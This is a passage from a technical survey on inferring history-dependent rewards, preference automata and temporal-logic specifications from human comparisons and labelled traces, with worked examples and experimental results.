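The mixed method always needed fewer membership queries, but on languages 4 and 7 the extra comparisons outweighed that saving, even with each membership query counted as eight comparisons. These were also the languages that needed the most membership queries to begin with.

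### When the teacher makes mistakes

REMAP cannot retract a teacher's answer. Suppose the teacher correctly gives AB a value of 1, but then says by mistake that AB and A are equally good. Unification gives them the same symbol, so A and every sequence tied with it also get a value of 1. When the teacher correctly says that another sequence is better than A, the solver has no higher value to assign it. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers and more realistic models of preference to future work.

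Even rare mistakes can cause trouble. If each of the 22 comparisons in the two-room run has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all of them will be right only about 32% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a much higher error rate, since a person chooses a sequence worth 1 over a sequence worth 0 only 73% of the time. In many preference datasets, people must also choose one of the two options, so their answer is random when the options are equally good. REMAP needs such ties to be reported.

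Shah's method can recover from some wrong answers. If a person prefers sequence A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of those answers must be wrong. The algorithm finds these contradictions and drops answers until some machine fits the rest. Shah tested this on one Tomita language by reversing 5%, 10% or 20% of the simulated teacher's answers, and the learner needed more questions as the error rate rose. A wrong answer that doesn't contradict any others stays in the data, so Shah suggests asking more test questions at the end.

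Random errors are also easier to overcome than structured ones. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) studied the sampling version of L*, which replaces equivalence queries with many random membership queries. This version worked well when the errors were random but poorly when they were structured. People's errors may well be structured. For example, someone who forgets the start of any long episode would give consistent answers, and a learner could recover a machine that also ignores the start of long episodes.

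*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with errors in the event labels instead. Sensor data may leave it unclear whether the robot entered room B, so the method generates several plausible versions of each recorded sequence and learns from those. This would help if the recorded events were wrong, but not if the person misjudged what the robot did.

No published experiment appears to have run REMAP with people as teachers. The two-room task would be small enough for a first study, which would need a few dozen comparisons per person. Asking each comparison twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, would show how often people contradict themselves and whether they report ties reliably. Learning from comparisons already collected avoids the strange questions, but the learner then can't ask about a sequence that would expose its mistake.

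## Can an automaton be learned from a fixed set of comparisons?

An algorithm can recover the right automaton from comparisons collected in advance if they contain no mistakes and cover certain sequences. However, checking whether they cover those sequences requires knowing the automaton. A learner that asks its own questions can look for the sequences as it goes.

### Preference automata

Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, give such an algorithm. Their example is a bee robot that pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its battery is limited, and rain or a bird can hold it up, so it may not get to every flower. Its supervisor distinguishes four outcomes:

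- **p₁:** tulips first, then at least one other type
- **p₂:** two types, starting with daisies or orchids
- **p₃:** only tulips
- **p₄:** no flowers, only daisies or only orchids

The supervisor likes p₁ best and p₄ least, and can't compare p₂ with p₃.

A preference automaton reads event labels and changes state as a reward machine does, but each state has a rank instead of a reward. A partial order determines which ranks are better than others. To compare two sequences, we run both through the automaton and compare the ranks of their final states. If the ranks are the same, the sequences are equally good. If the ranks differ, either one sequence is better or the partial order leaves them incomparable.

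*Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022), which introduced these automata, uses six states for the four garden outcomes. The states for no flowers, only daisies and only orchids share the lowest rank. They have to be separate because the same next flower can lead to different outcomes. Pollinating an orchid leads to p₂ if the robot has already pollinated daisies, but leaves it at p₄ if it has pollinated no other kind of flower.

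A numerical reward can't represent incomparability, since any two numbers are either equal or ordered. Incomparability also differs from indifference. A supervisor who is indifferent between p₂ and p₃ would prefer any improvement on p₃ to p₂, but a supervisor who can't compare them might not. Because of incomparability, *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) computes a set of policies that no other policy beats, and someone still has to choose among them.

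### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

Each comparison records that one of two sequences is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. As with reward machines, the goal is to find the smallest automaton that fits the data. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether some automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, so an efficient method that works for every set is unlikely to exist.

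The proof starts from ordinary automaton learning, where the data are lists of accepted and rejected sequences. Finding the smallest automaton that fits such lists is known to be NP-hard. The lists become comparisons if we call all accepted sequences equally good, all rejected sequences equally good, and every accepted sequence better than every rejected one. If a k-state automaton fits the lists, giving its accepting states a high rank and the others a low rank produces a k-state preference automaton that fits the comparisons. Conversely, if a k-state preference automaton fits the comparisons, we get a k-state automaton that fits the lists by accepting only in states with the accepted sequences' rank. A fast method for finding the smallest preference automaton would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

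These comparisons involve only two ranks and no incomparable pairs, so the difficulty comes from working out the automaton's memory. It would remain even if the supervisor could rank everything.

### Merging states

Rahmani and Fu's algorithm starts with more states than it needs and merges them, rather than searching for the smallest automaton. It extends a standard method called RPNI. RPNI builds a tree from the accepted sequences and merges its states in a fixed order, keeping each merge only if the resulting automaton still rejects the sequences it should (*Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms*, 2025).

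With comparisons, the algorithm first has to find the ranks. It puts two sequences in the same group if a chain of "equally good" answers connects them, and each group becomes a rank. It then orders the ranks using the strict preferences, including those that follow by transitivity.

Next, the algorithm builds a prefix tree, which has one state for each prefix of each sequence in the data. A state gets a rank only if its sequence appears in a comparison. The algorithm goes through the states in order of sequence length, shortest first, and tries to merge each with an earlier one. A merged state can have only one successor for each event, so one merge may force others. The algorithm rejects a merge if it, or any merge it forces, would join two states with different ranks.

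Rahmani and Fu's worked example has two events, *a* and *b*, and its tree has fifteen states. The true automaton tracks whether the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s are each odd or even. Sequences where both numbers are even have the rank blue, those where both are odd have the rank green, and the rest are orange. Blue and green are both better than orange but incomparable with each other.

| Merge attempted | Result | States left |
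|---|---|---:|
| *a* with the empty sequence | Rejected: *aa* (blue) would have to join *a* (orange) | 15 |
| *b* with the empty sequence | Rejected: *ba* (green) would have to join *a* (orange) | 15 |
| *b* with *a* | Rejected: *ba* (green) would have to join *aa* (blue) | 15 |
| *aa* with the empty sequence | Accepted, which also joins *aab* to *b* and *aabb* to *bb* | 12 |
| *ab* with each earlier state | Rejected | 12 |
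| *ba* with *ab* | Accepted, which also joins *baa* to *aba* | 10 |
| *bb* with the empty sequence | Accepted, which also joins *bbb* to *b* | 8 |
| *aba* with *b* | Accepted, which also joins *abaa* to *ab* | 6 |
| *abb* with *a* | Accepted, which also joins *abbb* to *ab* | 4 |

The four remaining states are the four combinations of odd and even. The states for *a* and *b* are both orange but stay separate, because another *a* leads to blue from the first and green from the second.

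### What the data must contain

A wrong merge doesn't always cause a clash. Suppose the two-room evaluator has compared all four two-trip episodes and judged AB and BA equally good, AA and BB equally good, and AB better than AA. The algorithm first merges A with the empty sequence, since no comparison rules this out. It ends with a two-state automaton that gives the high rank to any sequence with an odd number of visits to B. This automaton fits every comparison, but in three-trip episodes it ranks BBB above ABB, although only ABB covers both rooms.

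Rahmani and Fu call a sample *characteristic* if it rules out all such mistakes. For each state of the true automaton, take the shortest sequence that reaches it. The sample must then meet four conditions:

1. Each of these shortest sequences, and each of them extended by one event, is the beginning of some sequence in the data.
2. Whenever a shortest sequence and a sequence from the first condition lead to different states, the data contain both of them with the same continuation (possibly an empty one), and the answers imply that the results differ in rank.
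3. Some sequence in the data ends in each state.
4. For any two sequences in the data, the answers state or imply any tie or strict preference between them.

The first condition puts every state and transition of the true automaton into the prefix tree. The second makes every wrong merge cause a clash. A correct merge never causes one, because two histories that lead to the same state have equal ranks after any continuation. The fourth condition ensures that the ranks and their order are correct. Given such a sample, the algorithm takes polynomial time to return the smallest automaton equivalent to the true one. This does not contradict the hardness result, which covers arbitrary samples, including uninformative ones.

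For the two rooms, eleven sequences are enough to learn the automaton: the empty one, A, B, AA, AB, BA, BB, AAB, ABA, ABB and BBA. Six of them include both rooms and five don't. Nine ties can link the sequences within each group and one strict preference can order the groups, so ten comparisons are enough. REMAP, the query-based algorithm, needed at least 22, but only someone who already knew the automaton could be sure of choosing the right ten.

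### The garden experiment

Rahmani and Fu tested their algorithm on the garden with randomly generated sequences. A program used the true automaton to make all the comparisons, without errors. It compared each sequence with either a third or half of the others, and there were ten samples of each size. The table shows how many samples were characteristic and how many led to the correct automaton.

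| Sequences | Characteristic (one third) | Correct (one third) | Characteristic (half) | Correct (half) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Every sample of 100 sequences failed the second condition. With 300 or more sequences and the lower comparison rate, the only failures were of the fourth condition. This is probably because p₃ covers only sequences made up entirely of tulips, which are rare in a random sample. If no chain of ties connects these sequences, the algorithm treats them as having several ranks.

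Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others takes at least 10,000 comparisons. The human datasets described earlier had at most 2,000 per task. Random selection accounts for most of the 10,000, since 21 well-chosen sequences and 22 comparisons would be characteristic for the garden. Rahmani and Fu leave choosing informative comparisons to future work.

Human answers would also contain mistakes. If one answer in a thousand were wrong, 10,000 comparisons would include about ten errors, and a single false tie is enough to combine two ranks. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes a more tolerant rule for merging states when some recorded outputs are wrong. It rejects a merge only if the mismatches it creates would be too unlikely at the estimated error rate. With 20 observations and a 5% error rate, one or more mismatches would occur 64% of the time, but four or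 more only about 2% of the time. This rule would not repair a false tie, because Rahmani and Fu's algorithm sets the ranks before it merges any states.

People would also have to distinguish "equally good" from "I can't compare these". Forced-choice datasets record neither answer.

### Who supplies the event labels?

The garden learner receives sequences of labels such as "tulip, daisy", not video of a robot. A labelling function has to turn the video into labels, and the algorithm can't make up for labels that are wrong or leave out what matters. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example in which a robot must bring coffee to an office without meeting an obstacle. With a mistaken labelling function, no reward machine fits the rewards in this example.

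A person can write the labelling function by hand if the program can read the environment's internal state, but a robot with a camera usually can't read that state. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns the function from trajectories that people have labelled. Shehab and colleagues infer both the function and the machine's transitions from an expert's behaviour instead of judgments.

In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), an existing language model reads a written task description, lists the relevant facts and writes the reward machine. An existing vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, then classifies each fact as true or false in each image. The language model's machine matched an expert's in 114 of 120 runs, but the researchers used expert-written machines in the policy experiments.

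One false label may put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Parac and colleagues therefore have the agent track a probability for each machine state. On a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer and a window, this raised the success rate from 59% to 98%. On a task that involved closing and locking them, the agent succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% with perfect labels. The vision-language model was least reliable at recognizing a closed drawer or window.

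The method still needs some correctly labelled trajectories to estimate how often each label is wrong. It also needs someone to describe the task in words. People often give comparisons because they find it hard to say exactly what they want, in which case there may be no adequate description to take the labels from.

### Formulas in place of labels

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function. Each transition in a symbolic reward machine has a formula over the raw observation, such as 2 ≤ x < 3, and the machine takes the transition when the formula is true. If the observation includes the robot's coordinates, "in room B" can be expressed as a range of coordinates.

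The learner can also find the numbers in the formula. Krug and Neider give it a box template, which has a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. As in Xu and colleagues' method, a solver looks for the smallest machine that fits every trajectory whose rewards an earlier guess got wrong, but here it also chooses the limits. To stop two transitions from applying at once, each formula requires its own template to hold and the others to fail.

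In one test, an agent had to visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, earning 1, 2 and 10 points for the three stages. On a grid, the learned machine gave the correct rewards on every trajectory that could occur, and the agent learned an optimal policy. With continuous coordinates, the learned boundaries were slightly off, for example 4.99995 instead of 5, and the policy was good but not optimal. A standard agent that saw the last 100 states did worse than agents that were given the correct machine.

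Boxes work well for rooms and coordinates but would be a poor way to recognize a pollinated tulip from the pixels of a camera image, where the flower can appear anywhere. The method also needs the exact reward at every step, which comparisons don't supply. Given only comparisons, a learner would have to infer the formulas, the memory and the ranks all at once.

### Comparisons generated by an automaton

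*RLAF* ("reinforcement learning from automaton feedback"; Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) goes in the opposite direction. A designer supplies the automaton, a program uses it to compare trajectories, and a reward model learns from those comparisons.

The simplest version gives each trajectory the score

score = w_s × (subgoals completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal),

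where w_s is much larger than w_d. With weights of 10 and 1, a trajectory that completes one subgoal and ends four squares from the next scores 6, while one that completes the same subgoal and ends two squares away scores 8. The program prefers the second. Training then pushes the preferred trajectory's return above the other's by at least a fixed margin. The reward model receives the automaton's state as an input, so it doesn't have to learn what to remember.

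This way, the designer doesn't have to choose a reward for each transition, because only the order of the scores matters. In six simulated tasks, including crafting tools and moving warehouse stock, agents trained this way often learned more efficiently than agents with hand-written rewards or a standard reward machine.

However, no person judges the trajectories, so the comparisons contain only what the designer put into the automaton and the score. Suppose the designer's automaton accepts the two rooms in either order, but the person wants A inspected first. The program will rate AB and BA equally good, and a million more comparisons won't reveal the mistake. The distance term may also introduce a preference the person doesn't have, since someone who cares only about finished inspections would be indifferent to how close the robot came to the next room.

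Alinejad and colleagues prove that their method learns a nearly optimal policy if the generated comparisons agree with the true objective. Rahmani and Fu's experiment also used comparisons generated by an automaton, but the learner had to recover the automaton from them. When a human supervisor makes the comparisons, nobody has the automaton in advance.

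## How are temporal-logic objectives learned from labelled traces and comparisons?

A short temporal-logic formula can do the work of a whole automaton. The two-room reward machine has four states, but "eventually A, and eventually B" states the same objective in one line. A program can search for such a formula using traces that a person has marked good or bad, where a trace is the record of event labels or measurements from a trajectory. Comparisons usually play a smaller part. An expert writes the formula, and the comparisons determine the weight of each part. (The preference automata of Rahmani and Fu instead rank several such goals against each other.)

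### Truth and robustness

Linear temporal logic combines named facts, such as A for "in room A", with *and*, *or*, *not* and four temporal operators:

- **Next A** is true at a step if A is true at the following step.
- **Eventually A** is true if A is true now or at some later step.
- **Always A** is true if A is true now and at every later step.
- **A until B** is true if B is true now or later, and A is true at every step before that.

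The operators can be nested. Roy and Huang give the example of a delivery robot that must follow each pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else: *always* (if pickup, then *next* (no pickup *until* deliver)).

A formula in this logic is either true or false of a trace. Signal temporal logic also measures how clearly the formula is true or false, which is called its robustness. This logic works with numbers such as distance and speed, and its operators can have time limits, as in "within 10 seconds, come within 2 metres of B". Robustness is computed from each condition's margin, which is the amount by which the measurement meets or misses its threshold. *And* and *always* take the smallest margin, *or* and *eventually* take the largest, and *not* reverses the sign. The formula is true if the result is positive and false if it is negative, but a result of zero does not determine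 which.

Suppose the two-room robot must eventually come within 2 metres of a point in each room:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to A (m) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Margin for A | −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Distance to B (m) | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin for B | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The largest margin is 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so the robustness of the whole formula is 1, the smaller of the two. If the episode had ended after step 3, the largest margin for B would have been −0.5, and the robustness would also have been −0.5. Unlike a sum of rewards, the robustness depends on a single margin, so getting closer to B in the full episode would not raise it.

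### Searching for the smallest formula

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) search for the smallest formula that gives every trace the right label. A larger formula could memorize the data, as could a larger reward machine in Xu and colleagues' work.

They also use a SAT solver and try one formula size after another. For each size, true-or-false variables describe which fact or operator goes in each position of the formula and how the positions connect. Other variables track whether each part of the formula is true at each step of each trace.

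Suppose a person marks AB and BA as good and AA and BB as bad. The formula "eventually A, and eventually B" classifies all four traces correctly. Its size is five, counting every fact and operator, and every smaller formula misclassifies at least one trace. Given comparisons of the same four trajectories, the state-merging algorithm described earlier learned to check whether the number of visits to B was odd. A formula learner can't make that mistake because linear temporal logic can't express whether a count is odd or even. This restriction helps here, but it would be a problem if the person did care whether a count was odd or even.

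Preferring small formulas can also hide a labelling error. If the person marks AA as good by mistake, "eventually A" fits all four labels with a size of only two, so the error goes undetected. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) uses a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many constraints as possible instead of all of them. The learner can then ignore a label that would otherwise require a complicated formula, but this doesn't help here because the wrong label makes the formula simpler.

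Exact search also becomes slow as the data grow. In *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021), a SAT method given 1,000 traces per formula often ran out of time. A MaxSAT version never got beyond formulas of size 3. For one target of size 8, it returned a single fact that classified 91% of the traces correctly, so high accuracy doesn't show that a formula contains every requirement. Neider and Gavran's second algorithm can handle hundreds of traces by solving small subsets and combining the results in a decision tree, but it may not find the smallest formula.

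Roy and Huang's learner, which queries labels for traces that separate two candidate formulas, lists the formulas directly instead of using a SAT solver. For targets of size 7, this took 8.8 seconds on average, versus 22.4 for the SAT version. Including the initial sample, the learner needed an average of 16.2 labelled traces when any sequence was allowed and 12.5 when sequences had to be possible in a simulated environment. But the list grows quickly, and one run that allowed formulas up to size 9 generated 31 million of them and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

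The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup". Restricting the search with correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. Restricting it with incorrect hints reduced the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%, because the learner could choose a wrong formula that fitted both the hint and the labels. Incorrect hints did no harm when they only changed the order in which the learner considered candidate formulas. The simulated teacher never mislabelled a trace.

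### Templates and probabilities

An easier approach is to fix the form of the formula and learn only its numbers. A designer might supply the template "eventually come within d metres of B". If the two good traces come within 0.4 and 0.7 metres of B and no bad trace comes closer than 1.5, any d that is at least 0.7 and less than 1.5 fits the labels. The learner needs another rule to choose among these values. It also can't learn a requirement that the template leaves out.

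A learner can also keep several formulas and give each a probability. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) does this for formulas that combine conditions that must always hold, events that must eventually happen, and events that must happen in a certain order. The robot starts with demonstrations, then performs the task itself and asks whether the result is acceptable.

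The method favours strict formulas, because a trajectory is less likely to satisfy a strict rule by accident. When a demonstration satisfies two candidate formulas, each extra clause in a candidate doubles the likelihood of that demonstration under it. Suppose a robot is learning to set a table. Under the first candidate, it must never place the fork and must eventually place the bowl. The second adds that the plate must come before the bowl. If the two start out equally probable and a person gives two demonstrations, each placing the plate and then the bowl, the second candidate's probability rises to 80%. But the person may have put the plate down first without caring about the order.

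The robot can find out by placing only the bowl. Approval would be strong evidence against the second candidate, and rejection would be strong evidence against the first. In general, the robot chooses the performance that it currently believes has closest to a 50% chance of approval. In simulations, this method identified the true formula better than random performances or the same number of demonstrations. With demonstrations alone, the learner sometimes became confident in a formula that was too strict.

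Shah and colleagues then tested the method with 27 people, 15 in person and 12 over video. Each gave two demonstrations and judged three of the robot's performances. In the first task, the robot had to place all five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. In the second, it had to place the dinner plate and then the bowl, could choose whether to add a knife and fork, and had to leave out the small plate.

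The robot set the table correctly in every final test. The researchers also scored each learned formula's similarity to the true one as the number of clauses the two shared divided by the number of distinct clauses in either, then averaged the scores over the robot's beliefs. The median result was 0.83 out of 1. The true formula was the most probable one for 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task but only 2 of the 6 who taught the second. For five of the 27 people, the most probable formula was wrong by more than one clause. The final tests could not reveal an overly strict formula, because a robot with one can still set the table correctly. However, such a robot might refuse to place the bowl if the plate were missing.

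In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) use only demonstrations. A formula that accepts everything would fit any set of good demonstrations, so they also assume that the demonstrator tries to keep some quantity low, such as path length. If the demonstrator takes a detour, a rule probably required it. Nobody has to demonstrate spills or collisions, but the demonstrator must be able to perform the task fairly efficiently.

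### Fitting weights to comparisons

Labels of "good" and "bad" don't show which of two acceptable trajectories a person prefers. *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) introduced a logic that can rank them by multiplying the robustness of each part of a formula by a positive weight before taking the minimum or maximum. The original version requires known weights. Later work learns them from comparisons by searching for weights that give the preferred trajectory the higher score in as many pairs as possible.

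Imagine a rule that a car must keep a minimum gap from pedestrians and stay under a speed limit. The margins and scores for three rides are as follows:

| Ride | Gap margin (m) | Speed margin (m/s) | Unweighted | Gap × 1, speed × 0.5 | Gap × 0.25, speed × 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.025 |

The first set of weights fits a passenger who prefers ride 2, and the second fits one who prefers ride 1. Ride 3 breaks the gap rule, so its score is negative, and multiplying by positive weights can't change that. No set of comparisons can therefore make a rule-breaking ride score above a safe one. If a passenger prefers ride 3 anyway, the learner can't reproduce that answer and fits the others as well as it can.

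This guarantee covers only the rules in the formula. A car that brakes violently would count as safe if nobody had written a rule about braking.

The weights also limit which preferences the model can represent. If one safe ride has larger margins than another on every condition at every moment, no positive weights can rank it lower. But a passenger might well prefer the ride with smaller margins because the car was annoyingly cautious on the other ride.

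### Finding the best weights

When a formula has several layers, a single margin may be multiplied by several unknown weights. Solvers for linear problems can't handle products of unknowns, so earlier methods relied on random sampling or gradient descent, neither of which guarantees the best fit. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, turn the products into sums by taking logarithms:

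log(w₁w₂m) = log w₁ + log w₂ + log m.

The margin m is known, and the solver solves for the logarithms of the weights w₁ and w₂. Taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers, so it doesn't change which branch supplies a minimum or maximum.

Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the method first removes branches that can't affect the score, a step called structural pruning. In one of the paper's examples, a signal must lie between 0 and 5 at some point from step 3 to step 5, where its values are −1, 4 and 2. The margins are −1, 1 and 2. The *eventually* operator takes the largest margin, so the −1 can't determine the score under any positive weights, and the method removes it. If the whole formula is false, the method instead keeps the negative branches, uses their absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum.

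The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables limited to 0 and 1 record which branch supplies each minimum or maximum and which comparisons the weights reproduce. The solver maximizes the number of reproduced comparisons and, with enough time, can prove that no other weights would reproduce more.

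In a navigation test, a robot had to visit region A or B, continue to region C and avoid an unsafe area. The researchers generated five pairs of trajectories and three sets of preferences: an original set, the same set with one answer reversed, and the set with every answer reversed. The weights learned from each set led to a different route. The method therefore responds to small changes in preferences, but the test involved no people and did not check predictions on held-out comparisons.

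The second test ranked Formula 1 drivers at Monza. The formula had rules for laps completed, starting position, gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. Karagulle and colleagues fitted the weights to the results of the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and used them to predict the order in 2025. The table compares their solver with a random search that takes the best of 10,000 sets of weights. Each figure is the percentage of driver pairs in the right order, and the figures for the random search are averages over 1,000 repetitions.

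| Drivers | Lap-time rule | Training: random | Training: solver | Test: random | Test: solver |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finishers | Yes | 86.7 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| All | Yes | 81.2 | 85.3 | 78.8 | 85.3 |
| Finishers | No | 86.7 | 93.9 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| All | No | 81.3 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 64.7 |

The solver always fitted the training races better than the random search did, although it may not have found the best weights within its four-hour limit. On the test race, it beat the random search in only one of the four cases. It did worst when the lap-time rule was left out and drivers who didn't start or finish were included, because it overfitted the training races. The choice of formula can therefore matter more than finding the best weights. With only one test race, even the larger differences may be partly due to luck.

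### Comparisons from real passengers

An earlier driving study, *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023), did use human judgments. Eight people watched simulated cars approach a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, and each compared 50 pairs of legal trajectories per scenario. The researchers fitted weights to 35 of the pairs by random search and tested them on the other 15, repeating this with ten different splits.

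On the stop-sign task, the weighted formula correctly predicted 77.0% of test choices, a Bradley–Terry model 75.7%, and a support vector machine (a standard classifier) 76.7%. On the crossing task, the figures were 91.4%, 88.4% and 88.7%, in the same order. The other two models received a summary of each trajectory's frequencies and its unweighted robustness. The weighted formula did about as well as these standard models, or slightly better, but the study had few participants.

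The models differed much more in the safety test. The researchers trained all three on one participant's choices between legal trajectories, then tested them on pairs in which one car broke the stop-sign rule. The weighted formula chose the legal car every time, as its design guarantees, while the Bradley–Terry model did so in 40% of pairs and the support vector machine in 31%. After training on 50 pairs that included a violation, the Bradley–Terry model chose the legal car in 87% of test pairs and the support vector machine in 100%. Examples can teach the rule, but they don't guarantee that a model will follow it in new situations.

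The stop-sign rule required the car's speed to equal zero, a condition that can be satisfied only with a margin of zero. The rule's robustness could therefore never be positive, and all legal rides would tie. The researchers replaced the condition with a signal that is plus infinity when the car has stopped and minus infinity otherwise, so that the other margins determine the ranking.

Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods made worse predictions for people who contradicted themselves more often. The weighted method maximizes the number of answers it reproduces, so one mistake doesn't make the problem unsolvable, as it could in an exact search, but consistent errors still affect the weights. Karagulle and colleagues also found that even 50 pairs could overwhelm participants.

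### Who writes the formula?

Both weighted-logic methods need an expert to write the formula, but language models can now do some of this work. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses them to propose signal-temporal-logic templates for a four-legged robot. A program then fits the templates' numerical parameters to expert trajectories and discards any formula that the trajectories contradict. The robot learns to walk with a smoothed robustness score as its reward.

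In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), a language model turns a user's requirement into a formula, and the system translates the formula back into ordinary language so that the user can accept or correct it without reading any logic. In one example, a user asked for a blind to stay closed for the next five minutes, but the back-translation showed that the first formula only required it to be closed at some point during that time. After the user corrected this, the model replaced *eventually* with *always*.

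On 500 requirements written by experts, this raised one of the strongest models from 89.0% to 99.2% accuracy, with an automated judge playing the user. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 17.6% to 48.0%. Telling the models to try again helped much less than telling them what was wrong. In 280 sessions with real users, 72% ended with an accepted formula within ten rounds, and the four strongest models reached 92.5% to 100%. Experts checked 634 accepted formulas and found five errors.

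Like the written task descriptions in *RM-VLM*, this helps only people who can put what they want into words. Comparisons could still set the weights in an existing formula, but they wouldn't add a rule that nobody had stated.

### Can people check a learned formula?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic because people can read it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that claimed such formulas were interpretable, none of which had tested this on anyone other than its authors. They then tested 62 people, some of them experts in formal logic. For each of 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag, participants judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

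Average accuracy was 45%, compared with 33% for guessing evenly among the three answers. Participants tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid, so they often missed rules that allowed a loss. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident when right and when wrong. Participants said they preferred English to formulas or decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy.

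This finding is compatible with Ye and Yin's results because the tasks were different. Ye and Yin's users checked whether a sentence matched what they had in mind, while the capture-the-flag players had to work out everything a set of rules would permit. Reading a formula also seems easier than writing one. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), as Siu and colleagues describe it, people trained in temporal logic made many mistakes when translating English into formulas but did well when translating formulas into English. A person can therefore understand a learned rule but miss a loophole that an agent will find.

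Learned weights are also easy to misread. Karagulle and colleagues (2025) describe them as showing the relative importance of each part, but the largest weight often doesn't mark the most important rule. In the table of rides, speed decides the unweighted score of ride 1, but reducing the weight on the gap to 0.25 makes the gap decide it instead, because *and* takes the smallest score. Under *or*, a larger weight gives a satisfied part more influence.

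Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of the behaviour a formula allows, or asking them to choose among several formulas instead of approving one. The traces that Roy and Huang generate to distinguish two candidate formulas could serve as these examples. The two-room evaluator could see that "eventually A" isn't enough just by watching the robot visit room A twice.

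## What can comparisons determine about a history-dependent reward?

Several rewards could explain a person's answers even if the person compared every pair of trajectories as often as we liked. The reward is then only *partially identifiable*. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the set of rewards that fit the feedback the feasible set.

The size of this set depends on what the learner is meant to recover. The ordering of trajectories from best to worst is the easiest to determine. The return function is harder because it also specifies how much better one trajectory is than another. The reward for each step and the hidden state it depends on are the hardest.

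### From choices to returns

If the person never makes a mistake, the comparisons determine only the ordering of the trajectories. Any returns that rank the trajectories the same way would produce the same answers, and a history-dependent reward can produce any returns, for example by assigning the whole return to the last step.

Comparisons constrain a reward more tightly if it depends only on the current state. If someone is indifferent between seven visits to room A and five visits to room B, then r(B) must be 1.4 times r(A). If the reward can depend on history, the fifth visit may be worth less than the first, so the same judgment doesn't determine the ratio between the rewards for single visits.

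*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how far various kinds of data determine current-state rewards. If a person compares trajectory fragments of every length without error, the comparisons determine the reward up to a positive scale factor in some environments. In others they determine less, sometimes only the order of the step rewards and which are positive, negative or zero. In both cases, the comparisons don't determine the rewards for impossible transitions.

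Bradley–Terry comparisons are more informative because the frequency of each choice reveals a difference in returns:

R₁ − R₂ = ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability of choosing trajectory 1. A person who chooses AB over AA 73% of the time values it 1 point more, and 88% would mean 2 points. This holds whether or not the reward depends on history. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine every return, apart from a constant added to all of them.

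Noisy answers thus leave less ambiguity than perfect ones, as Skalse and colleagues point out. But this result requires the errors to follow the assumed formula exactly and the person to answer each question many times. If we don't know how noisy the person's answers are, we can't determine the scale of the returns. A difference of 0.5 would also produce a 73% choice rate in someone twice as sensitive to differences.

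Questions about gambles can reveal the same information without relying on mistakes. If a person is indifferent between BA for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of AB and a 10% chance of AA, the return of BA must be nine tenths of the way from AA to AB. Such answers determine the returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

### One ordering, two best policies

If actions have predictable results, the ordering of trajectories is enough to find the best policy, because the agent can follow the best trajectory available. If results are partly random, the ordering may not be enough, because choosing between a safe policy and a risky one can depend on how far apart the trajectories are in value.

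Drago and colleagues give an example with three trajectories and two policies. The two utilities agree on the ordering:

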